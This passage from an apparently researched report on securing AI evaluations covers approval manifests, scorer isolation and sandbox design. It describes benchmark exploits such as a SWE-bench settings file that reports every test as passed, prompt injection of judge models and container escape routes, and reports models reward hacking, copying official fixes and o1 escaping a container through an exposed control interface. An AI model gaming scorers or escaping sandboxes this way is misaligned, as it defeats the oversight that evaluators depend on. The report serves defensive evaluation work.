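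The remedy is to install every package while building the environment image, before the reviewer approves it. If a task requires the agent to choose and install packages itself, the operator can provide a fixed local copy of the package collection and list the copy's digest in the manifest.

Hosted models are harder to pin to an exact version because they run on the provider's machines, and the provider can change a model without changing its name. In the example, the laboratory can hash the weights of its own model (the numbers that training produced), but the judge model belongs to another company, so the manifest can only list its dated version name. The harness can also record the model identifier in each reply, as SaltBench does, but that identifier is still the provider's own claim.

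Even so, recording the identifier prevents simple mistakes. For a day, Hickey attributed ten sets of runs to the wrong model because a results table had no model column. A laboratory that needs firmer evidence could use a judge model with downloadable weights. It could also have the hosted judge grade the same small set of transcripts before and after the run, and investigate if the grades shift by more than their usual variation.

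A hosted service may also add abilities. In five of SaltBench's runs on Google's Gemini models, the client gave the agent web search results, although the first versions of the paper described the agents as cut off from the network. Hickey disclosed this and removed the five runs from his comparisons.

Another difficulty is that building a program twice from the same source code often produces different bytes, because the build tools insert the time, a directory name or some other detail of the machine. If a build is not reproducible, a reviewer who has read the source cannot confirm that the image came from it by rebuilding and comparing digests. The manifest still identifies the finished image exactly, but the reviewer has to trust that whoever built it used that source.

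The condition of the machine can also affect a result. In SaltBench, the scorer first reported that one piece of code did not build, but the same code later passed all 24 tests. Hickey did not establish why. On another occasion, 24 processes left over from one run continued for more than three hours, overlapping with 11 of the 16 runs in that batch whose cost Hickey measured. A new virtual machine for each task would prevent such leftovers.

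Finally, people may edit the code after approval. The launcher will refuse the edited version, but an operator who gets a new approval partway through a set of runs can still mix the two versions. Three of SaltBench's results reached the planned three runs only by including a run from a later version of the harness, and two of these also mixed two client versions. Hickey says it is unsettled whether the later harness changed any outcome. Each run in such a set might match an approved manifest, but no single manifest describes the combined result. A published score should therefore come from runs with the same D, or list each D separately.

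### PySyft: approval by the owner of the data

PySyft is open-source software from OpenMined that lets researchers analyse data they are not allowed to see. A data scientist writes a function and asks the data owner to run it on the private data. The scientist can first test the function on mock data, which stands in for the real data, according to OpenMined's *Code API (.code)*. In OpenMined's tutorial *Part 4*, a cancer research centre receives a request to run a breast cancer experiment and reads the submitted code before testing it.

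The data owner then approves or denies the request. According to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*, the record of a request includes the scientist's name and institution, the public keys of the scientist and the approver, timestamps, and a history of status changes. The guide lists no expiry date or code digest, though the software may store a digest elsewhere.

PySyft can also limit what an approval covers. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes one policy that allows the code to run only on a named asset and another that limits the number of runs, often to one. These policies do not check what the code does with the data. In one of the guide's examples, the approved function simply returns its input, which would be unsuitable for private records unless another rule filtered the output. OpenMined therefore says the policies work together with manual review.

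The same process can work for AI audits. *OpenMined*, a page on the UK government's website, describes running a PySyft server in a company's own cloud so that outside researchers can audit its unreleased assets. According to the page, a company that builds its own interface for auditors can decide which audits are possible. With PySyft, an auditor can write a new test and ask for permission to run it.

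For the 500-task evaluation, PySyft would handle submission, review and the limit on runs. But the laboratory would both approve the code and operate the server, which readers would have to trust. PySyft mainly protects an asset's owner from the person who wants to use it, whereas readers of a score need protection from the owner. Approving the code would also not determine the whole environment, because scientists request custom container images separately.

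### in-toto and SLSA: statements about how software was made

in-toto is a framework for signed statements about the steps that produced a piece of software. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting these steps, uses it to record a build. The statement gives the digest of the finished file, the parameters that the user chose, the files that went into the build and the system that carried it out.

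Suppose the red team asks a build service to make the environment image from the main branch of its project. A branch moves whenever someone adds a commit, so its name does not identify the exact source. The SLSA statement therefore records both the requested branch and the commit it pointed to during the build. A reviewer can check that this is the commit they read. If the build is not reproducible, the statement still links the image to its source, provided that the build service can be trusted.

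In SLSA, the identifier of the build system stands for all the software, hardware and people that must work correctly for the statement to be true. Anyone checking a statement must accept only particular pairs of signer and build system. Otherwise, a signer could sign statements about builds on an unrelated system. Checkers should also reject parameters they do not recognise, since these might alter the build. An evaluation launcher should likewise reject unfamiliar settings.

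The list of input files may be incomplete. SLSA's example is a build script that downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive. The statement should list both downloads, but even Build Level 3, one of SLSA's stricter levels, requires this only on a best-effort basis, though it does require the user's parameters to be complete.

SLSA version 1.2 has one track for builds and another for source code, and neither covers running an evaluation. An evaluation framework could use the same format, with the manifest as the input and the score and log as the output, but its designers would have to choose which settings to include. SLSA also has a format for reporting that someone has checked a statement against a policy. Since version 1.1, it has recommended including the policy's digest in that report, so that readers know which rules the checker applied.

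### SaltBench: digests without a separate reviewer

SaltBench comes closest to the full chain for an AI evaluation. Before the first run of an experiment, Hickey saves a dated commit that fixes the tasks, the agents' instructions, the checker, the stopping rules and the predictions. He calls this commit the freeze and treats it as the authorisation to begin. He does not edit these items afterwards, but adds any later change as a dated amendment before the first run it affects.

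One file lists the digests or exact versions of the tools, prompts, instruction files and checkers, and another lists container images by digest. For the earlier stages that used public datasets, each run's record contains the freeze commit, the digests the script checked, the model identifier from every reply and the digest of the transcript.

Hickey reports that there is no record of which version of the harness and tools produced each run in the main experiment. He had to work this out later and calls the result "a reconstruction after the fact and not a receipt". His evidence that this experiment used the same client as an earlier stage is that the file sizes match, which is much weaker than a matching digest because two different programs can have the same size. Even a careful operator can therefore have a complete list of digests and still be unable to prove that a particular run used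 the code they identify.

SaltBench also has no independent approval, since nobody outside the project had to agree to the plan. Hickey designed the method under test, directed the writing of the tasks and authorised the runs. His dated commits do make later changes visible.

| System | Who approves | What it enforces | Main gap for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySyft | Owner of the data or model | The code runs only on a named asset, a set number of times | The approver also runs the code |
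| in-toto and SLSA | Nobody approves in advance, but a user checks the statement against expectations | Nothing during the build itself | The list of input files may be incomplete |
| SaltBench | The experiment's author | Scripts refuse files with the wrong digest | No outside reviewer, and no build record for the main runs |

An operator could combine SLSA statements for the images, a PySyft-style request for the approval, and SaltBench's refusal rule in the launcher.

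### What reviewers miss

Comments in the code may mislead a reviewer. One of SaltBench's scoring programs was described in a comment as running in a sandbox, but when Hickey searched the file, he found no code that created one. The program had been running unconfined. A reviewer should ask to see a protection work rather than rely on a description of it.

Tests can also miss faults. Three checks in a SaltBench grader rejected legitimate helper code of the kind that the method under test encouraged agents to write. One of these faults appeared in the third real run, after 58 prepared test cases had passed. The checks were more likely to reject work from agents using the method than from the other group, so they could have made the method look worse than it was. For the 500 tasks, the reviewer could ask which scorer errors would favour the laboratory and which would favour the red team.

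Code that worked in one evaluation can also fail in the next. One SaltBench scorer grouped runs by problem and by the agent's instructions, which was correct until a new experiment also gave some agents a formal specification. The scorer would have mixed agents that had the specification with agents that did not, without reporting an error. Hickey noticed this by building one run and inspecting its files before he built the other 56. A small trial under the approval record gives a reviewer the same chance to catch such a problem before the full evaluation.

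Some of an evaluation's code is impractical to read. A modern evaluation may depend on hundreds of packages, its environment image contains compiled programs, and a dishonest author can encrypt a file, as happened with the solutions in OB-1. Running the code on mock data helps, but a malicious program could behave well whenever it detects a test. Realistically, the reviewer can reject files that nobody can explain, insist on well-known versions of packages, and rely on the sandbox for the rest.

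Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest. If the laboratory leaves a configuration file out of the manifest, the reviewer may never see the file, and the launcher has no digest to compare it with. If the launcher makes only the listed files available, the omission causes an error because the harness cannot find the missing file.

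### When a change needs fresh approval

The launcher requires a new signature whenever D changes. The reviewer can compare the two manifests to see which items differ, instead of rereading everything. A spelling correction in a file that neither the model nor the scorer reads may take a minute to approve. A change to the scorer, a task, a prompt, a time limit or the network policy needs a proper review, because it can alter the score or what the test code can reach.

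An evaluation's manifest should include even settings that seem harmless, so that changing them needs approval. SLSA allows build parameters such as a deadline or a priority to be left out after careful analysis shows that they do not affect security. In an evaluation, however, a deadline can easily change how many tasks an agent completes, even though it would not change a finished program in a build.

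SaltBench is a good example of a late change. In the main experiment, the harness would not start 24 planned runs because four of the five problems lacked a formal specification. Hickey could have influenced the results by writing the missing specifications by hand, so before editing any problem, he added an amendment that fixed the rule for producing them. A tool would extract each specification from the withheld reference solution, but it first had to reproduce the one existing specification exactly.

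A reader should trust a change more if it was made before anybody saw a result. If the red team corrects its scorer at that stage, the correction is unlikely to favour a particular outcome. Once the laboratory has seen the score, both sides know which corrections would help them. The reviewer can still approve a genuine fix, but the laboratory should publish the old score next to the new one and explain the difference.

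The code may need fresh approval even when D stays the same. The provider may announce a new version of the judge model under the old name, or somebody may discover a serious flaw in a listed package. The laboratory may also want to use the approved attacks on a different machine or a newer agent. The launcher can detect a new machine or agent if the approval record names the old one. It cannot detect a new model version or a newly discovered flaw, so the reviewer needs a way to withdraw an approval before it expires.

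The hardest case is a mistake discovered during the run. Suppose the red team finds after 300 tasks that the attack program for task 417 is broken. The laboratory can finish the run and report the flaw, or it can stop, get approval for a corrected manifest and run all 500 tasks again. If it replaced the file and continued with the remaining 200 tasks, the final score would not come from a full run of either manifest.

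## Keeping the scorer out of the tested agent's reach

The score can be false even when a launcher starts exactly the approved code, because during the run the tested agent may be able to change the scorer, the files the scorer reads or the result it writes.

### Where a coding benchmark places its trust

SWE-bench gives an agent a software project and a bug report from GitHub. The agent edits the project, and its edits become a patch, a file that lists every changed line. The harness applies the patch to a copy of the project in a container and runs two sets of tests there, as Epoch AI describes. One set should pass only if the patch fixes the bug, and the other checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The test program prints a result for each test. The evaluator reads these results and marks the task as solved if every required test passed.

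The trust boundary separates what the operator controls from what the agent can influence. In SWE-bench, the printed results come from the agent's side, because the tests run in the container that holds the agent's patch. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent can exploit this. SWE-bench restores the test files it knows about before the tests start, so an agent gains nothing by rewriting them. But it leaves any other files that the patch adds, including a kind of settings file that the test program loads automatically. Code in that file runs in the same process as the tests and can change every reported result to a pass. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line file that makes almost every SWE-bench task pass without fixing a bug.

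A manifest would not reveal this because the tests, scorer and container image would all match their digests. The false result comes from the patch, which the agent writes during the run.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues, a group at UC Berkeley, reviewed reported cases of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task. They sorted the causes into eight classes:

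| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect scoring | In FrontierSWE, the agent and the scorer use the same sandbox one after the other |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
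| Remote code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench does this with answers to its database tasks |
| Prompt injection of a judge model | The agent's answer can contain instructions to the judge | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts wrong or padded answers | In WebArena, one long list of common values passes many tasks |
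| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The scorer skips a check or passes work by default | MLE-bench does not count a submission as failed if it crashes the grader |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator believes a result that the agent could have written | OSWorld compares files from a virtual machine that the agent controls |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | An AgentBench container can control the host's container software |

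Some of these flaws do little harm alone. Internet access, for example, may not matter if there is nothing useful online. But the flaws become more serious in combination. In AgentBench, the evaluator runs the agent's text as code inside a container that can control the host's container software, so an agent could use its answer to a database question to take control of the whole machine.

The paper turns the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One question is whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container or virtual machine. Another is whether the scorer silently leaves crashed tasks out of the total, which would raise a score in the same way as dropping time-outs.

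### What BenchJack found

Going through 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark takes a long time, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through an audit. They used Anthropic's Claude Code as the coding agent. The audit has three stages:

1. In reconnaissance, BenchJack reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks and maps the points where the agent's output reaches the evaluator.
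2. In the flaw scan, it checks the code for each of the eight classes and records where each flaw is, which tasks it affects and how serious it is.
3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks, runs it and improves it.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way with an unmodified evaluator, and it can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run. These rules matter because an operator who can edit the scorer can obtain any score.

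Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks with BenchJack and obtained near-perfect scores on nine. Its exploits succeeded on all 369 tasks in OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use), all 17 in FrontierSWE, 74 of 75 in MLE-bench and 5,000 of 5,030 in NetArena. AgentBench was the exception because it combines several kinds of task, and the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

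BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws. This count is less certain than the exploit results, because BenchJack ran the exploits but inferred many of the flaws from reading the code. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than several other classes of flaw, but a single one could expose every task, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat.

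The MLE-bench result is also open to question. The exploit reconstructs the answers from a downloaded public dataset, although BenchJack's instructions forbid the agent to download files to cheat. The exploit still shows that the answers can be recovered, but a stricter reading of the rules would exclude it.

The group had already published a smaller set of exploits in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that these scored 100% or close to it on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. The later paper reports success on every OSWorld task, so the tasks the first exploit missed were also insecure.

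### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. But BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked the repaired versions, and only four of the ten repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The group repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times on these, and the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100%, but AgentBench started much lower, with 300 of its 903 tasks exploitable.

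Zero means BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a different attacker might, particularly since Claude Code wrote both the attacks and the repairs. An audit, like a score, also applies only to the code it examined. BenchJack attacked a version of Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks, the same number as version 2.0, and the benchmark has since reached version 4.0.

The benchmarks that resisted repair ran the agent and the evaluator in the same process. Wang and colleagues say that code edits cannot secure such a benchmark, and that its designers have to separate the two. Wang told Buntz that older software development methods had an explicit stage for system design, which the designers of many agent benchmarks skip.

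### What models have been seen to do

BenchJack's results show that cheating is possible, and IQuest-Coder-V1 is an example of a model that cheated in an evaluation its developer then published. IQuestLab released the open coding model in early 2026 and claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues, citing a report on the model's GitHub page, say the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking through the project's saved history and copying the official fix.

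The container images were at fault. AiCybr's blog review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, explains that IQuestLab had used outdated images that still contained later commits, including the fixes. IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, which IDS Lab Asia's *IQuest-Coder-V1* also reports. One commenter on the technology forum Hacker News assumed an honest oversight because IQuestLab had published the records of what its agent did. Listing the outdated images in a manifest would not have prevented the mistake.

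The correction lowered the score less than the amount of copying suggests. On 500 tasks, 81.4% is 407 correct answers, and a quarter of those is about 100. If the model could not have solved any of those tasks without copying, its score would have fallen to about 61%. It lost only 26 correct answers, so it could probably solve most of the tasks on which it had copied. This comparison is rough because scores vary between runs and IQuestLab ran the second evaluation itself.

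Other models have cheated too. Buntz reports that METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, including in every run of certain research-engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function. Superconductor, a company that benchmarks coding agents, describes 12 runs (ten with Grok 4.5 and two with Composer 2.5) in which the agent searched GitHub for the official solution. The agents in these 12 runs and in IQuest-Coder's looked for answers without tampering with the scorer, a simpler method than any of BenchJack's exploits.

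A benchmark designer could object that a purpose-built exploit does not show that any published score is inflated. BenchJack studies the evaluator's source code before it writes an attack, whereas an ordinary agent is trying to fix a bug and may never look at that code. BenchJack's instructions also call for a script to replace the model wherever the benchmark has a working default agent. For those benchmarks, the exploit shows that a model could send the harmful output, but not that any model would do so on its own. A submitted score of 100% would also attract immediate suspicion.

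As the objection says, BenchJack's results cannot be used to estimate how inflated published scores are. The one before-and-after comparison here, IQuest-Coder's, shows a difference of 5.2 points, far less than a near-perfect exploit could add. But 5.2 points is enough to change a ranking, and few readers would find it suspicious. The objection is even weaker for an adversarial evaluation, where an attacker may have weeks to study the scorer. A successful exploit is therefore a good reason to want more evidence before trusting a score from the same benchmark, even if no published result is known to be false.

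### Scoring in a separate environment

An operator can look for cheating in the transcripts afterwards, but it is safer to make the scorer unreachable. This takes five steps:

1. **End the agent's processes.** The harness shuts down the agent's whole virtual machine, so that no background program can change a file while the scorer reads it. Processes can outlive a run by accident, as in SaltBench.
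2. **Export only declared outputs.** The manifest states which files count as the agent's answer, with their format and maximum size. The harness copies only those files and discards everything else. It refuses links, because a link could point to a file on the operator's own machine.
3. **Start a fresh environment from the approved digest.** The launcher creates a new virtual machine from the scorer's image in the manifest and copies the exported files into it. Any test runner or system program that the agent altered is gone.
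4. **Keep the answers outside the agent's environment.** Reference solutions and hidden tests exist only in the scoring environment, which starts after the agent has stopped.
5. **Parse outputs as data.** If the scorer expects a number, it accepts only a number and never runs the agent's text as code. It does not turn a missing or malformed result into a pass.

In the 500-task evaluation, the scorer has to determine whether the password left the agent's machine. A log file on that machine would be poor evidence, because an attack program could write a false entry and the agent could delete a true one. A simulated mail server in another virtual machine could keep the record instead, and the harness would pass it to the scorer. The scorer also needs its own sandbox, because Inspect would otherwise run it in the process that holds the laboratory's access key.

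#### When the submission is itself a program

A fresh environment does not fully protect a coding benchmark, because the scorer has to run the agent's code to test it. In the SWE-bench exploit, the harmful settings file is part of the patch, so exporting the patch brings the file into the new environment.

The harness could reject patches that add or change such files. This is simple, but it would also reject the occasional legitimate fix that needs a new setting, and an attacker might find another type of file that the test program loads.

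A better design runs the checker and the submitted program in separate containers. Suppose the task is to repair a function that sorts dates. The checker sends the program a list of dates, receives the sorted list and compares it with the expected answer, which never leaves the checker's container. A program that returns a wrong list cannot make the checker mark it as correct. Many existing tests call a project's internal functions directly, so benchmark designers would have to rewrite them to work this way.

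#### Answers that remain within reach

Keeping answers from an agent takes more than deleting a file. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive. The password prevented agents from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

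MLE-bench has a less obvious leak. It takes public datasets from machine-learning competitions and holds back part of each as a private test. File permissions protect the private part, but the script that splits the data uses a fixed random seed, so it chooses the same rows every time. Anyone with the script and the public data can therefore work out the private answers. To fix this, the designers would need a secret seed or unpublished data.

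For coding tasks, the project's history needs the same care. Superconductor now keeps only the history that leads up to the starting commit. It removes links to other copies of the project and deletes later commits that the version control software would otherwise keep for a while. The agent can still see earlier changes, as a human engineer could. Superconductor also blocks direct web access because the agent could otherwise download the original project with its full history.

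### Checking the scorer before approval

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of flaws. They distinguish two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed in detail, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

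An easy way to find such problems is to run an agent that does nothing. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes impossible requests, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it, and counts these tasks as successes if the database stays the same. A do-nothing agent therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The reviewer of the 500 tasks could run a similar check with an agent that refuses every request. That agent would withstand all 500 attacks, so the red team should also measure whether the tested agent still does its ordinary job, such as sorting invoices.

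Unexpected successes in trial runs are another warning sign. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. For one type of attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed this test repeatedly, and found that the agents could contact the server directly because it was on the same container network. Blocking that route cut the success rate by 10%. For another attack, the scorer looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the database had run it, which inflated results by 32.5%.

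### Weak tests

A secure scorer can still give wrong results if its tests are poor. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu and colleagues found two problems in SWE-bench. Some tasks had too few tests to catch a wrong patch, and the program that reads the test results missed some of them, for instance when a test's entry ran over several lines. After correcting that program, Yu and colleagues identified 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had marked as passed, and 64 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. According to Zhu and colleagues, this work also means that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong.

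Human review had not caught these mistakes. OpenAI had 93 software developers check the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, three to each task. Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors.

Tests can also cover too narrow a range of inputs. KernelBench varied the numbers it gave to a submitted program but not the size or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld instead understated one agent's performance. Websites had changed since the designers wrote the tests, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered the agent's score on them by 28 points. Separating the agent from the scorer would not have prevented any of these errors.

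### Judge models that an agent can persuade

A judge model has to read the agent's work, which can always contain words meant to influence the judge. An agent might write that the user has already confirmed the result, or that the grading rules require a pass. Wang and colleagues recommend putting clear markers around the agent's text, fixing the format of the judge's reply, and comparing the judge's results with rule-based checks where possible. They also suggest removing text that looks like instructions and having the judge assess specific claims or actions instead of the full transcript. These measures make it harder for an agent to influence the judge but cannot rule it out.

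A judge can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive it. In WebArena, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues recommend a trial that measures how often a judge's verdicts match human verdicts and its own earlier ones.

The transcripts of the 500-task evaluation contain attacks that the red team wrote to manipulate a language model, so an attack that fails against the agent might still affect the judge. The laboratory can answer the simplest question without the judge by searching the mail server's record for the exact password. That search would miss a password that the agent wrote in another alphabet or split across several messages, so the judge is still useful for the remaining transcripts. People should also grade a sample of those, including some that the judge rated as clear.

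## Limiting what test code can do to the machine it runs on

Running the scorer in a separate environment protects the score only while the test code stays inside its own sandbox. Code that takes over the host machine can change the scorer and the log, and read anything else the operator keeps there. The difficulty of taking over the host depends largely on how much of it the sandbox shares.

### Six levels of isolation

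A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data. A flaw in the code that handles any of these requests may let the program do something the operator meant to prevent. Most sandboxes differ in which kernel handles the requests and how many they let through.

| Level | Shared with the host | What a fault there would expose | Main cost |
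|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Kernel, and any files the limits leave open | The operator's files and other programs | Many ordinary programs fail |
| Container | Kernel | The whole machine, including its other containers | Little loss of speed |
| Container with its own user-space kernel | Kernel, but only through an intermediary program | The intermediary first, then the kernel | Slower system calls, and some software fails |
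| Micro virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | The host and its other virtual machines | Fixed memory, and often no graphics processor |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, with more simulated devices, and hardware | The host and its other virtual machines | More memory and a slower start |
| Separate hardware | Network and administration tools | Whatever those connect to | Price, and a slow reset between tasks |

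Process limits suit short programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes Judge, a sandbox that tests language models' solutions to coding problems. Judge drops its administrator rights before it runs a program, blocks the program's network access and confines the program to part of the file system. A function that sorts a list can work under these limits, but an agent that has to install software or start a web server usually cannot.

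A container looks like a whole machine to the agent, but it shares the host's kernel. When OpenAI needed to run large numbers of model-written programs, it decided that ordinary containers were too risky because a malicious container could compromise the host. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), it chose gVisor, a user-space kernel, which imitates a kernel but runs as an ordinary program. gVisor sits between the container and the host and handles the container's system calls itself, so an attack on a flaw in the Linux kernel reaches gVisor's code instead.

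gVisor can look less secure than it is. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for the organisation's evaluation platform Hawk, notes that some interfaces blocked in an ordinary container appear open in gVisor. These are imitations, and using them does not affect the host. METR therefore advises evaluators to judge an escape by whether the code reached the host, and not by whether a dangerous-looking interface is visible.

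A micro virtual machine has its own kernel but only the few simulated devices it needs, so it starts faster than a full virtual machine and gives an attacker less hypervisor code to attack. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed, is a well-known example. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that large cloud providers typically use Firecracker or gVisor, whereas much open-source agent software uses ordinary containers.

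METR offers two kinds of micro virtual machine and documents their drawbacks in unusual detail. In one, a task cannot exceed its memory allowance even briefly, 32-bit programs do not run, and the Chromium web browser's built-in sandbox fails. The other can be slow when a task starts many programs in a row. On half a processor, it started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 in a less restrictive mode. The delay comes from recording each start before allowing it, and it disappeared when 64 loops of program starts ran at once.

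A full virtual machine simulates more of a real computer. It can run an ordinary desktop operating system, which matters for a test of office work. But each extra simulated device adds code that may contain a flaw.

Separate hardware removes the shared hypervisor and the shared processor. When two programs share a processor, one can sometimes infer the other's secrets from small differences in timing. But the operator has to wipe the machine between tasks, and an attacker with enough control may leave something behind in its firmware. The main practical reason to use separate hardware may be that some tasks need a graphics processor, which none of METR's hardened sandboxes can use. Those tasks run in an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel. For untrusted code, METR suggests either dedicated machines or compensating measures such as closer monitoring.

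Nobody has measured how much safer each level is than the one before. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. The order in the table is therefore based on how the designs work. It agrees with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Marchand and colleagues, the Centre treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum and recommends a restricted container inside it.

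### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released a set of sandbox plugins for Inspect in August 2025. The harness stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, which keeps the agent's commands away from the access key for the model.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can execute code.
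- Host isolation prevents code from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox.
- Network isolation controls which other systems the code can reach.

An evaluator sets each axis separately. A model that answers questions with a calculator needs little host isolation because it cannot run arbitrary code, while a coding agent needs strong host isolation even without internet access because it can run almost anything. For the 500 tasks, the laboratory must allow a wide range of tools, because an attack that relies on running a command cannot work on an agent that is unable to run one. The laboratory therefore has to compensate with stricter limits on the other two axes.

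The toolkit has three plugins. One runs groups of containers with Docker, the most common container software, and another runs them with Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have adopted parts of the toolkit.

A harness kept outside the sandbox can still be reached, because it receives the output of every command. UK AISI says agents may in future try to attack Inspect's Python code through the output they return, and that it is considering defences. In 2025, its main concern was still that agents would damage infrastructure by accident.

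The separation also works only if the operator uses it. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts Inspect's unisolated "local" option to runs that are already inside another sandbox. METR does not allow the option on Hawk, because the agent's commands would have access to the harness's files and credentials.

### A policy for the 500 tasks

The manifest for the 500 tasks requires a new virtual machine for each task, with 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. The laboratory also has to decide what to put in each machine and what the code may do there.

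A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. The laboratory can avoid mounts by copying each task's files into the virtual machine. The UK AI Security Institute explains that an agent able to write to a mounted folder could edit the settings file for later sandboxes and give them more privileges. Inspect now blocks writable host mounts in Docker by default, but it does not block other dangerous settings, such as access to the host's devices or to the control interface of the host's container software.

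The sandbox should contain no real credentials. Its only password should be the invented one that the attacks try to steal, and the model's access key stays with the harness. Some commercial tools for coding agents similarly keep credentials outside the sandbox. A University of Cambridge guide describes a sandbox where a user can sign in to Claude from inside, while the resulting session token stays on the host.

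**Running the agent as an ordinary user** rather than root, the Linux administrator account, makes many attacks harder, but some tasks were not designed for it. On Hawk, an image that expects root will not start under this rule, so METR leaves the rule off by default, even in its strict mode, and removes most of root's powers instead. The red team should therefore build its images for an ordinary user from the start. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a capable model may still gain root inside its container, so this rule cannot replace the virtual machine.

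The policy should limit disk space, the number of running programs and the size of any output, as well as processor and memory use. Otherwise, one attack program could slow down or crash other tasks on the same host and change their results. The limits can also cause errors. By default, Inspect keeps at most 10 MB of a command's output, and its built-in sandboxes silently discard the beginning of anything longer. A scorer that reads a long result from this output could miss part of it. Reading the result from a file is safer, because Inspect reports an error when a file exceeds the size limit for files.

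**Each task gets a fresh sandbox.** Reusing one would let the attack in task 12 leave a program running during task 13. *SeClaw* (2026), a system for testing the security of agents, creates a container for each run and destroys it afterwards. Hawk also replaces the disk and network rules for every attempt. If a virtual machine takes 30 seconds to start, starting 500 takes just over four hours one at a time, or 10 minutes if the laboratory runs 25 at once. Restoring a saved state may be faster. Rashidi describes a system, DeltaBox, that does this in milliseconds by storing only what has changed.

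The simulated mail server runs outside the agent's sandbox and keeps its own record. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, does the same with its simulated email and customer databases.

A policy also needs a rule for what to do when one of these protections is unavailable. In strict mode, Hawk refuses to start the run rather than use a weaker sandbox, much as a launcher rejects a file with the wrong digest.

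Pinning every version in advance conflicts with security updates. Pinning an environment image by its digest also preserves any flaws in it, and Inspect does not check whether the host's container software has the latest security updates. The laboratory should be free to update the host without a new approval if it records the versions in the log. A newly discovered flaw inside the image is harder to handle, because repairing it changes the manifest. The virtual machine gives the laboratory some protection while the reviewer considers the change.

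### How often agents escape from containers

An agent may leave its sandbox even when nobody has asked it to. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 found that the operator had left the container software's control interface exposed, and used it to start new containers and read protected files.

UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure this ability. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent inside a container with a deliberate weakness must try to read a file on the machine running the container. That machine is also virtual, so an agent that succeeds is still inside a second sandbox. The agent has a command line and is told to escape, but is not told which weakness is present.

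The tasks cover three layers of container software. Four concern orchestration, which manages containers across many machines, and involve problems such as excessive permissions and exposed secrets. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs each container, and involve problems such as containers with too many privileges, an exposed control interface and known software flaws. The other six concern the kernel.

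Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on every task. They rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to between one and two hours at level 5. The table shows the share of successful attempts for eight of the models, with the last column counted from the full results:

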